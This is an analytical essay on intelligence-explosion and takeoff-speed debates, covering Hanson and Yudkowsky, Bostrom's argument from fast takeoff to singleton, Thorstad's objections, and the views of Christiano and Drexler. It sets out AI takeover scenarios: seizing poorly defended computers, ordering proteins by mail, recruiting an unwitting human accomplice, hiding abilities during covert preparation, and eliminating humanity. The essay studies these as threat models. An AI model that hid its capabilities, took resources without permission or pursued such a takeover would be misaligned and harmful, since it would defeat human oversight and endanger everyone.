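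A year of thinking is worth a year of research only if the researchers never have to wait for anything, and Good's machine would have to wait for an outside chip factory. This is why it matters that nanotechnology comes first in the story. Yudkowsky observed that in 2008 a laboratory battery that was 50 percent better was just another news item, because it made no difference until someone worked out how to manufacture it. If countries could rebuild everything at once, the same news might set off a military crisis.

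Yudkowsky did not believe this scenario, because he thought someone would probably use such computers to build a dangerous AI first. He told the story to show that races become less stable as competitors produce for themselves more of what they used to get from others, which follows from his assumptions. He allowed that the race could stay balanced if everyone traded every improvement, or if most of the research that helped each group came from outside it. The order of inventions also matters, because if the first emulations arrive while computers are slow, they might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owner no special advantage.

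Hanson granted that one group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last breakthrough in modelling brains when the computers to run them cost far less than human wages. But he could not see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead. He also expected it to start selling emulated workers once they became substantially cheaper than human ones, even at the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. Yet even a one-year lead would be long in the fast economy Hanson foresaw. If output doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in a year. Hanson could be relaxed about such a lead only because he thought the leader would not grow that fast without everyone else.

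### Automation and local production

Hanson answered *Total Nano Domination* on the same day by posting selections from "Dreams of Autarky", and he also replied in the comments. Yudkowsky had argued that automating one step brings only a marginal improvement while people still do many of the others, because the machines cannot run at full speed. He expected the number of people to fall gradually, until the few who remained were more like system administrators than assembly workers. Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase bit by bit, but added that this is little evidence of where production happens. Different groups might specialise in automating different stages and ship parts to each other, so a factory with no workers could still have many suppliers.

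Yudkowsky had no real answer to this. He pointed out that special-purpose chips do many tasks far faster and that sending data costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does its hard work on its own processors instead of sending it to specialized chips elsewhere. He admitted that the example proved nothing about nanotechnology.

In *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson drew a different lesson from computers. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge machines, because processing was cheaper on a big one. They overlooked the trouble of administering a shared machine, and people eagerly bought personal computers even though the processing cost more. Hanson suspected that futurists had generalized too much from this and now expected everything to become personal and local. Large plants can produce at a lower cost per unit. When a plant processes bulk materials, its throughput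 tends to rise with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the volume costs about four times as much and halves the cost per unit. Small plants save on transport and can offer more variety. Hanson thought the balance would depend on how these factors changed over the coming decades, and noted that computing was already becoming less local again.

These reasons apply to a business, but a machine preparing to seize power might accept higher costs in return for independence or secrecy. Hanson answered that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for such a machine to build its equipment undetected. Yudkowsky thought it could order a few proteins by mail from a laboratory under some pretext. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories, and they can replicate. Hanson was struck by how much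 intelligence this required. A week-old box that had done nothing visible except order proteins would have to be able to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Neither man described in detail how the machine would do this, although this step would end its need for suppliers.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* describes another scenario, which doesn't need this step. An AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or it sells a service with practically unlimited demand and rents huge amounts of computing power, using only half of it for paid work. Ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI only ten times faster, but that would cut fifty years to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger stock of machines. The AI's growth could be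 explosive, and perhaps lead to sole control, while it still depended entirely on other people's chips and electricity and was far from self-sufficient production.

### What minds can sell each other

A project that made all its own parts could still lose its lead if rivals learned its methods. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that rival AIs mostly could not. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if both run the same code. They would need a special language to trade what they had learned, and trading would be much harder if their designs differed. In 2008 nobody could buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. Researchers found it easier to start with some examples and let the program learn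 everything again.

Yudkowsky expected the same barrier to keep improvements in an AI's code from spreading to other projects, because a program can change itself far more easily than it can sell the change to a program with a different design. Some general insights would be worth selling. But a buyer that could understand and install such an insight would already be capable of AI research, and he thought the intelligence explosion would normally have started before many such buyers existed. Much of his argument depends on this last claim, which is a guess about timing. Because the barrier is between machines, it also wouldn't stop an engineer from taking an idea to a rival project while people still do the design work.

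Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that nearly every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles and later converges, citing steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He argued that visionaries and academics had little reason to make their AI systems compatible, but that commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he added that a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, and that an AI working alone would need a huge advantage to make up for the help it lacked. Both men were extrapolating from the AI of their day, which deep learning soon changed.

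Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded improvements and advanced together, biological humans could adopt almost none of the improvements, and the AIs might agree among themselves to take over jointly. If that agreement held, the result would resemble Bostrom's alliance of leading powers, a singleton formed without one project growing alone. This is a reason to worry about AI, but it gives up the claim Hanson was disputing, that one project could grow alone.

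### What widens the gap between competitors

Hanson's most useful contribution may be a list of fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. He introduces it with the example of firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones. The table shows six of the factors and where each came up in the argument about AI.

| Factor | Effect on the gap | In the debate |
|---|---|---|
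| Cumulative advantage: past wins help a competitor win again | Widens it | Yudkowsky gave this much of his attention |
| Lumpy design: quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it | Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights, Hanson many small ones |
| Grab it first: seizing and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Widens it | Poorly defended computers on the internet |
| Interdependence: competitors need inputs from each other | Narrows it | A complete nanofactory would end much of it |
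| Information leaks: others can copy the best | Narrows it | Yudkowsky saw high barriers between different AI designs |
| Shared standards: others can make use of what leaks | Narrows it | Hanson expected them to develop |

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more, many of which Hanson adopted. One of his additions was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson was not sure he understood this, and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

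Hanson also applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, the largest possible gap. When farming spread in Europe, Africa and Bali, he reports, invading farmers contributed only about 20 to 50 percent of the later population, and the rest came from locals who learned the new techniques in time. The gap was smaller still with industry. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thinks it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from them. He attributes the shrinking gap mainly to technological diffusion, as information leaked more easily and standards became more common. However, counting descendants understates what the industrial leaders gained. Hanson acknowledges that they gained more in output, and in the nineteenth century European states ruled a large part of the world without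 replacing its population.

### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky stated the issue most clearly in a comment describing three possible technological landscapes. In a smooth landscape, no competitor takes everything, even if none of them share their discoveries. In a somewhat steep one, if the competitors don't share, one pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they do share, the leader controls too little of the total progress to dominate. In a landscape with cliffs, or one where progress is naturally hard to share, one competitor may make a discovery that lets it take over the world, even if they had all traded everything up to the day before. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably in the steep landscape and AI in the one with cliffs.

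He added that a competitor might leave a sharing arrangement and keep reading what the others publish. If ten equal groups pool their results and one stops contributing, it works with ten groups' results while the others have nine, an advantage of about 11 percent. This hardly matters in a smooth landscape, but it could grow into dominance if it compounds for long enough.

Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if, other things being equal, a local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The definition doesn't specify whether the winner would use that power, or for what. It also doesn't mention production, so a project that bought all its chips could still be the winner.

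Hanson objected that almost any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way, because each project then hoards its discoveries for fear that the others will. Yudkowsky replied that this prophecy could fulfil itself only in the steep landscape. He argued that hoarding changes little in a smooth landscape, and that where there are cliffs, sharing does not prevent one project from winning. Hanson accepted that an argument about landscapes might work in principle, but said he had not yet seen one good enough to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

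### What each side had to go on

Much of Yudkowsky's case for cliffs came from a model of computer progress. He argued that if computing power grows exponentially while human researchers do the work, its growth rate should rise with computing power once the researchers run on the latest chips. His formula is d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. If *y* is the logarithm of computing power, *Y*, this is the superexponential equation d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*², whose solution reaches infinity in finite time. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it would take a remarkable coincidence for diminishing returns to cancel the effect so exactly that progress stayed at a pace comfortable for humans.

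Hanson replied that loops of this kind are everywhere. Better transport permits larger and more specialised industries, including makers of transport equipment. A larger population contains more inventors. Usually dozens of such factors interact, and the total is still ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps. Anyone who picks two factors that speed each other up, and ignores diminishing returns and all the other factors, can get a formula that goes to infinity. He compared this to a firm that justifies a million-dollar investment because profits soon reach billions in one of the two broad classes of demand model it has examined. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few companies do grow like that. Hanson agreed that some things explode, but said that being able to model an explosion is very weak evidence that one will happen.

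Hanson estimated that a machine that went from unimportant to world-dominating in a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, doubling about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky thought this misrepresented him. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. He said his argument would still hold if the fast phase took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. On the slower schedule, then, one project's sole control would depend on secrecy or defence as well as growth.

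They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth, and he distrusted ideas invented for a single unprecedented event. Yudkowsky answered that those economists had only studied economies of human minds. He was right that this leaves something out. A hundred times as many researchers cannot do in one year what the original number would do in a hundred, because each generation of ideas builds on the last. Models that treat labour as a single quantity, as Hanson's did, do not distinguish between more researchers and faster ones. But this is an argument for faster progress in general, not for one project growing alone, because a world full of fast minds could progress together.

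Hanson thought the disagreement was about whether progress depends mostly on architecture, the few most basic features of a mind's design, or on content, the many small things it knows. A few discoveries could be decisive if architecture matters most, but it is hard to imagine one project racing ahead if content matters most and developers share it. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, and that even this would be nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky's main evidence for architecture was that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans can do immensely more. Hanson attributed that difference to culture, which lets people keep what earlier generations learned. If so, the difference is weak evidence about undiscovered designs for minds.

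Yudkowsky showed that a project's gains compound through the work it does for itself, and that a race between projects that each made their own parts and did their own research would be much less stable than a race between ordinary firms. He assumed that some project could become this self-sufficient before its rivals came close, and that a few insights into the design of minds would be enough. Hanson showed that neither automation nor a self-reinforcing loop implies that one group will leave the rest behind. But he assumed that AI developers would converge on common standards soon enough to matter, and that the leaders' advantage would keep shrinking, as it had from the first humans to farming and from farming to industry. In 2013 he granted that AIs' ability to deliberately change their own design would be new, and he called the earlier transitions a useful but weak guide.

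## 2014: Bostrom's argument from a fast takeoff to a singleton

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about what a project would have to make or discover for itself before it could leave everyone else behind. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, approached the matter through timing. He asked whether the leading project might finish its rise to superintelligence before its rivals were far into theirs. He doesn't number the steps of his case, but they are roughly these:

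1. Someone builds a machine that matches a human adult in general intelligence.
2. The takeoff, or passage from that level to superintelligence, then lasts a few years at most and possibly only hours or days.
3. Rivals in strategic technologies are usually a few months to a few years apart, so a takeoff this short gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.
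4. A power with superintelligence and such an advantage uses it to form a singleton.

Bostrom considers the last three steps likely but not certain, and gives no figures. If each had a 70 percent chance given the steps before it, the chance of all three happening would be about 34 percent. He also describes ways for a singleton to form after a slower takeoff, so the singleton hypothesis doesn't depend on this sequence alone. None of the steps requires the singleton to produce everything it needs.

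### How long the takeoff would last

Bostrom's takeoff begins at the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. It passes the combined ability of all humanity in 2014 and ends far above that, at "strong superintelligence". This end point is a higher standard than his 2003 definition of superintelligence, which compared the machine only with individual brains. But because the baselines are fixed at 2014 levels, a machine that completed the takeoff might still face opponents with powerful AI.

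A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could use the security systems they already had but could not develop new ones. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, everything depends on earlier preparations. Bostrom concedes that no change this large has ever happened at the moderate or fast speed. He still thinks the slow kind least likely, for reasons that he organises around an equation:

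rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance is the effort divided by the improvement it produces. Any forecast therefore has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities will change.

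The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world, including the semiconductor industry. At the "crossover", the system begins to contribute more than the other sources combined.

Bostrom works through two cases. In one, recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*, and the system does all the work, applying effort equal to its intelligence, *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives exponential growth, *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level. If *k* is 12 months, intelligence doubles every 8.3 months.

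In the other case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/*I*. Before the crossover, outsiders supply a constant effort *c*, and d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Bostrom sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. At the crossover, the system's own effort has grown to equal *c*, and from then on it counts as well:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

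| Months after crossover | Intelligence (crossover = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2 |
| 12.2 | 4 |
| 14.9 | 8 |
| 16.4 | 16 |
| just under 18 | 1,000 |

At 18 months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom expects physical limits to intervene before then, and offers both cases only as illustrations.

His reasons for expecting low recalcitrance concern algorithms, content and hardware. If one missing insight has held up human-level AI, the first machine built with it might jump straight past human level. A system that read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware.

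The points about content and hardware fit large language models badly. Developers train these models on much of the internet before they reach human level, and run them on huge, expensive computer clusters. Bostrom had allowed for both possibilities, which is one reason he did not rule out a slow takeoff. He also argued that a takeoff could be fast without low recalcitrance if effort rose quickly enough, first because a promising project attracts money and researchers, and later because the system does the work itself.

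### Whether the growth would continue

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't think this is physically impossible, but he considers it an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off. A well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

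Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because firms used far more labour and capital to make up for an eighteen-fold drop in research productivity. Using machines as researchers would not remove this obstacle, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

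An explosion can still happen if ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows fast enough to compensate. The chip figures illustrate this. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, growing roughly three-million-fold over that period. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and their numbers had grown with chip capacity, research effort would also have risen three-million-fold, when the work needed only eighteen times as much. This calculation leaves out the laboratories and factories that chip research also needs, which programs cannot supply by thinking.

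Economists express this as a ratio, λ/β, where λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and its effective labour grows in proportion to its efficiency, *A*, then d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β). Growth is faster than exponential if this ratio is greater than 1. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives an explosion, while a β of 0.8 gives growth slower than exponential.

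Nobody has measured this ratio well for frontier AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about the whole economy, calls the objection that research may be harder than expected "rather weak". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns to software research may be high enough, but that the evidence is inconclusive. It also reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach human level.

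Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer with this ratio. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much the whole can speed up, as in Amdahl's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar limit into a growth model. In the model, some research tasks still need people, and research capacity eventually depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective computing power or the decline in the human share of the work.

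Delay is also a bottleneck. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies "generation time", the time a system takes to go once around the feedback loop. He proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and the gains add up without limit. A fixed minimum delay, like the three-month wait for chips in the example about Good's machine, therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time.

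But it doesn't rule out an explosion. If each generation takes six months and adds the square of its capability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within two years. The outcome depends heavily on how the gains change. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example in which each gain is half the one before, so the system never gets beyond twice its original intelligence, however fast the generations pass. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, but their total grows without limit.

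Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For the games, at least, this depends on the scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. But the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks believers in an intelligence explosion to specify a measure of intelligence on which such claims make sense. Ord also sees that this measure is missing, and observes that recent models describe an explosion in the efficiency of AI labour, not in intelligence itself.

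The philosopher David Chalmers had tried to supply the missing premise by proposing that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also doubtful evidence about intelligence, since many people at least as intelligent as Turing could not have done what he did.

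Thorstad makes a similar complaint against Bostrom. He grants that programmers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, and that a program can learn from larger collections of text, but argues that neither is much reason to expect rapid growth through many orders of magnitude. Bostrom himself expected emulations to become harder to improve once the most obvious inefficiencies were gone.

This leaves the fast takeoff possible but poorly supported. A takeoff that eventually slows could still produce a singleton. Suppose two projects six months apart both level off at a thousand times human ability. Diminishing returns would let the follower catch up eventually, but the leader would be far ahead for a while and might use that time to stop the follower.

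### A head start and the length of the takeoff

To judge how far apart competing projects are likely to be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted for military or symbolic reasons. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 60 on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, four on satellites and on intercontinental missiles, and one on human spaceflight. All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concludes that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several would probably go through a slow one at the same time, and that either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff.

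Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead is decisive even though the two takeoffs overlap. Each project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower starts in month 6, so it reaches the crossover in month 15. For three months, the leader is strongly superintelligent while the follower still depends mostly on human designers.

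A takeoff could instead last twenty years, fifteen before the crossover and five after it, with the same six-month lead. If capability doubles once a year in the last phase, the leader will be only about 1.4 times as capable as the follower when the leader finishes, which is probably not enough to dominate it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, later argued that a slow takeoff can also give a decisive lead.

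In both examples the follower learns nothing from the leader. Like Hanson, Bostrom recognises that copying helps followers and that gaps were longer in the past, as when China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. But he thinks a follower that is too far behind may be unable to use what it learns. Once an AI has replaced the people working on a project, rivals would also have no disgruntled employees to bribe or hire away. Even a rival that could watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach.

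Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of this chapter. One reader asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might be slow to admit its own approach was losing, or might have unsuitable computers. Such delays would matter in a one-year takeoff but barely matter in a twenty-year one.

A small project also has to make up for its size. In a guest contribution to the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. A small group usually sells its technology, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. A reader objected that the team would only need to overpower armies, or could steal what others produced.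 Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that others were more likely to seize the assets of a dominant firm. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise.

Christiano's figure is for a small private team. Bostrom expected governments to take over any project they believed was close to a takeoff, and a project backed by a great power would need a much smaller jump. Grace added that AI could become far more productive than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if its many copies worked for different owners.

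### Whether the leader would use its advantage

Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, during its four-year nuclear monopoly. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike to stop others from building the bomb. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because opposing countries could outvote the Soviet Union. No singleton formed, although the American lead was longer than most on Bostrom's list.

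Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine might show less restraint than people or states. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of ten times as much. A machine might take such gambles if its goals made each additional resource as valuable as the last. It would not necessarily share the moral rules that forbid people from taking some actions regardless of the benefit. It might also predict the results of a takeover better than human revolutionaries, who have often been disappointed.

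People who seize power together must also worry about each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred take control from the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty might later push out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each member therefore has a reason to keep to the existing rules, but a single unified agent doesn't face this risk. Finally, world conquest in the 1940s would have killed an enormous number of people, whereas a state or machine with vastly better technology might disarm everyone without killing anybody, or persuade them to disarm.

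These are good reasons to think that some machines would use an advantage that a human government would not. How many would do so depends on their goals. Bostrom observes that agents whose wants are limited would prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a fight in which they might get nothing. And if people still control the machine, they will still have scruples and distrust each other, though the machine's advice and weapons could make conquest look less risky.

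### From borrowed hands to its own factories

Bostrom describes four phases in which a machine that begins as software might take over the world, and he focuses on what the machine could do. The right-hand column of the table covers the same phases in terms of supply.

| Phase | What the AI does | What it gets from others |
|---|---|---|
| Before criticality | Helps to improve itself | Most of the design work, and all its equipment |
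| Recursive self-improvement | Becomes better than its programmers at AI design, and its ability soars | Computers and electricity |
| Covert preparation | Hides its abilities, makes plans and gathers resources | Bought or stolen computing power, laboratories and human helpers |
| Overt implementation | Acts openly, and builds on a massive scale | Little or nothing, if it has nanotechnology |

In the last phase of Bostrom's scenario, the superintelligence might eliminate humanity with weapons it had secretly spread around the world. Or it might ignore people and cover the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computers, killing them by destroying their habitat. Bostrom also mentions a machine that gains power by manipulating politics or financial markets. That machine would take over a working economy and could keep using it, but he thinks this route might be unnecessarily slow.

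Part of the machine's dominance comes from how Bostrom defines its powers. An agent has a "superpower" in a task such as technology research or economic productivity only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same superpower. Bostrom holds that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers on his list, which also includes strategy, hacking and social manipulation. But this follows only if the machine has no near-equal, which he assumes at the start of the scenario.

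The book has no separate argument that one agent could produce everything. Bostrom expects the machine to buy or seize what it needs at first and later invent a replacement for its suppliers. He thinks growth through software might double capability in seconds, while growth that requires new computers or factories would take longer. Chip factories normally take years to build. He expects superintelligence to shorten this radically, but he doesn't explain how it would do so before it had advanced manufacturing of its own. The crossover measures only design effort, so a system could be well past it while other firms still made every chip it ran on.

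To show how a superintelligence could go from software to building factories, Bostrom borrows a scenario from Yudkowsky. The machine orders proteins by mail, and an unwitting person mixes them into a crude molecular factory that builds better ones. Bostrom calls the details unknowable and intends them only as an illustration. He argues that a cleverer agent would find a better plan, so the plans people can think of set only a lower limit on what is possible. The argument is reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't estimate how long the machine would depend on its suppliers, during which they could fail to deliver or refuse to.

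The book comes closest to a claim of self-sufficiency with the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". An agent is above this threshold if it could eventually colonise and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe, provided it was patient, took care to avoid its own extinction, and faced no intelligent opposition. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that controls a nanotechnology assembler. The superintelligence could develop any other useful technology in time, and send out probes that build copies of themselves from asteroids and planets.

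This would be autarky on the largest possible scale. But the threshold is so low that Bostrom thinks humanity passed it long ago, perhaps when people had only stone axes and fire. Humanity lacks unity and wisdom. The singleton here can be a whole civilisation under one political structure, so being above the threshold doesn't mean that a single mind or firm could produce everything.

The definition also concerns what an agent could eventually reach, not whether it would survive losing its suppliers tomorrow. Bostrom describes a lower "short-term viability" threshold, below which a species soon dies out, for example because its population is too small. A machine that destroyed its suppliers too soon would fall below this threshold. He says that in today's world a superintelligence could start with just an ordinary screen, because it could use the screen to recruit a human accomplice. The accomplice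 would bring access to other people's laboratories and factories.

### If several powers come through together

Bostrom also considers multipolar outcomes, in which no agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of Grace's reading group, notes that the small space he gives them probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that they are less likely or less important. Assuming cheap machine substitutes for human workers, little regulation and secure property, he predicts that wages would fall to about the cost of the substitutes, possibly below what a person needs to live. Owners of capital would receive nearly all of an enormous total income. If new digital minds were entitled to resources from a common pool, their population would grow until resources became scarce.

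Bostrom doubts that such a world would stay divided. One power might win a second transition, for example if emulated researchers invented self-improving AI. By then research might run thousands of times faster than human research, so a lead of a few days could be decisive, as in Yudkowsky's story of rival emulations. But Bostrom notes that the advantage disappears if spying and copying speed up just as much. He also thinks a power of digital minds would have less to fear from retaliation, since it could restore its dead from backups.

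Organisations might also simply grow. A large firm or state loses efficiency because its members pursue their own interests and it must supervise them. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that copies of one emulated mind might be so loyal to their group that they would accept deletion when it no longer needed them. Such a group could train some copies as accountants and others as engineers, or staff an army and police force with copies of one trusted mind. This may be the book's best reason to expect concentrated production, because such loyalty would weaken one of the main limits on how much a single organisation can do for itself. But the group might have a narrower range of talents than its rivals, and a large organisation can still find it cheaper to buy many things than to make them.

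The remaining route is a treaty, whose members could avoid wars and arms races but would need some way to detect cheating. Reliable lie detectors might help, though a leader could order a violation and then have the memory of the order erased. The members would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. An agent that could bind itself irrevocably might announce that it would accept no less than 99 percent of the gains. The others would then have to choose between one percent and nothing, unless they had already bound themselves to refuse unfair offers.

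Bostrom sees no clear reason why such bargaining would delay an agreement for long if one was possible at all, so a singleton might form by treaty almost at once. If bargaining failed, one side might win a war and form a singleton, or the conflict might never end. An agency strong enough to enforce a treaty against its members would in effect be a singleton, even if it left all production to them.

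## 2018 to 2024: gradual growth, many systems and the size of a lead

Bostrom doubted that a world of several powers would stay divided for long. From 2018, two other accounts replaced his picture of a single superintelligence in much of the field. Paul Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy before anyone had a superintelligence. Eric Drexler expected superintelligent ability to come as many services rather than one agent. Under both accounts, a single self-sufficient producer is less likely, but one owner could still end up in control.

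### Weaker AI first

Christiano had already doubted that a small team could outcompete the rest of the world. He set out his wider view in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His main premises are that people can build a somewhat worse version of a machine before the machine itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a superintelligence would affect the world almost as much. If both are true, the first superintelligence will face firms and armies that already use systems nearly as good, rather than an economy like that of 2018.

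Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by past standards. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied a similar test to history, checking whether each doubling of world output came after an earlier one that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which any estimate of output is very rough.

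Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees looks like a counterexample to the second premise. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so that ability could have jumped as a side effect. Developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expects it to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a system can have 95 percent of the necessary design and far less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost complete an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction. He also thought regulation might keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so that growth would stay near 5 percent a year until a far stronger system killed everyone. Christiano grants that nuclear weapons were a sudden jump, and he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

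By December 2026 world output had not doubled in any four-year period, so the growth that Christiano expected to come first had not yet happened. This would count against his prediction only if a superintelligence arrived without such growth. But research could speed up well before the economy does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the algorithms, which requires no new factories. Soon after such systems exist, automated researchers could outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. A developer that kept these automated researchers to itself might advance very quickly while world output hardly grew.

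Gradual progress can also be quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. If that share rose steadily, a developer six months behind would be at about 87 percent when the leader reached 100 percent. If the missing 13 percent included chip design or weapons research, the leader would have a large advantage.

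Christiano's view is about the timing of takeoff and doesn't address who owns the AI. A slow takeoff gives rivals longer to copy the leader, and anyone trying to produce everything alone would have to replace an economy that AI had already made far more productive. But one company could in principle own most of the AI throughout the takeoff. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* therefore treats a takeover without any sudden step as possible, though less likely.

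### Services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputed that the feedback loop would run inside a single machine. People develop AI by trying out network designs, writing training procedures, testing the results and fixing what goes wrong. Drexler argued that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate or speed up every human task, including these, and each improvement will make the next one easier to find. This could be an intelligence explosion without any machine having to rewrite itself. The research process would improve and produce a stream of stable systems that each do a particular job.

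Drexler calls these jobs services. A superb translation system might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would only turn one text into another. One of the services would be developing new services. In slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he equates this ability with general intelligence, because a user who needed something new could have a system built for it.

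Drexler gives practical reasons to expect this arrangement. A company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars can combine the experience of every car, perhaps millions of miles a day, and send each one the improved software. A car that learned alone would fall behind. He also points out that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, whose members know different things and divide the work. He applies the division of labour to machine intelligence, much as he had earlier applied it to the devices in a nanofactory.

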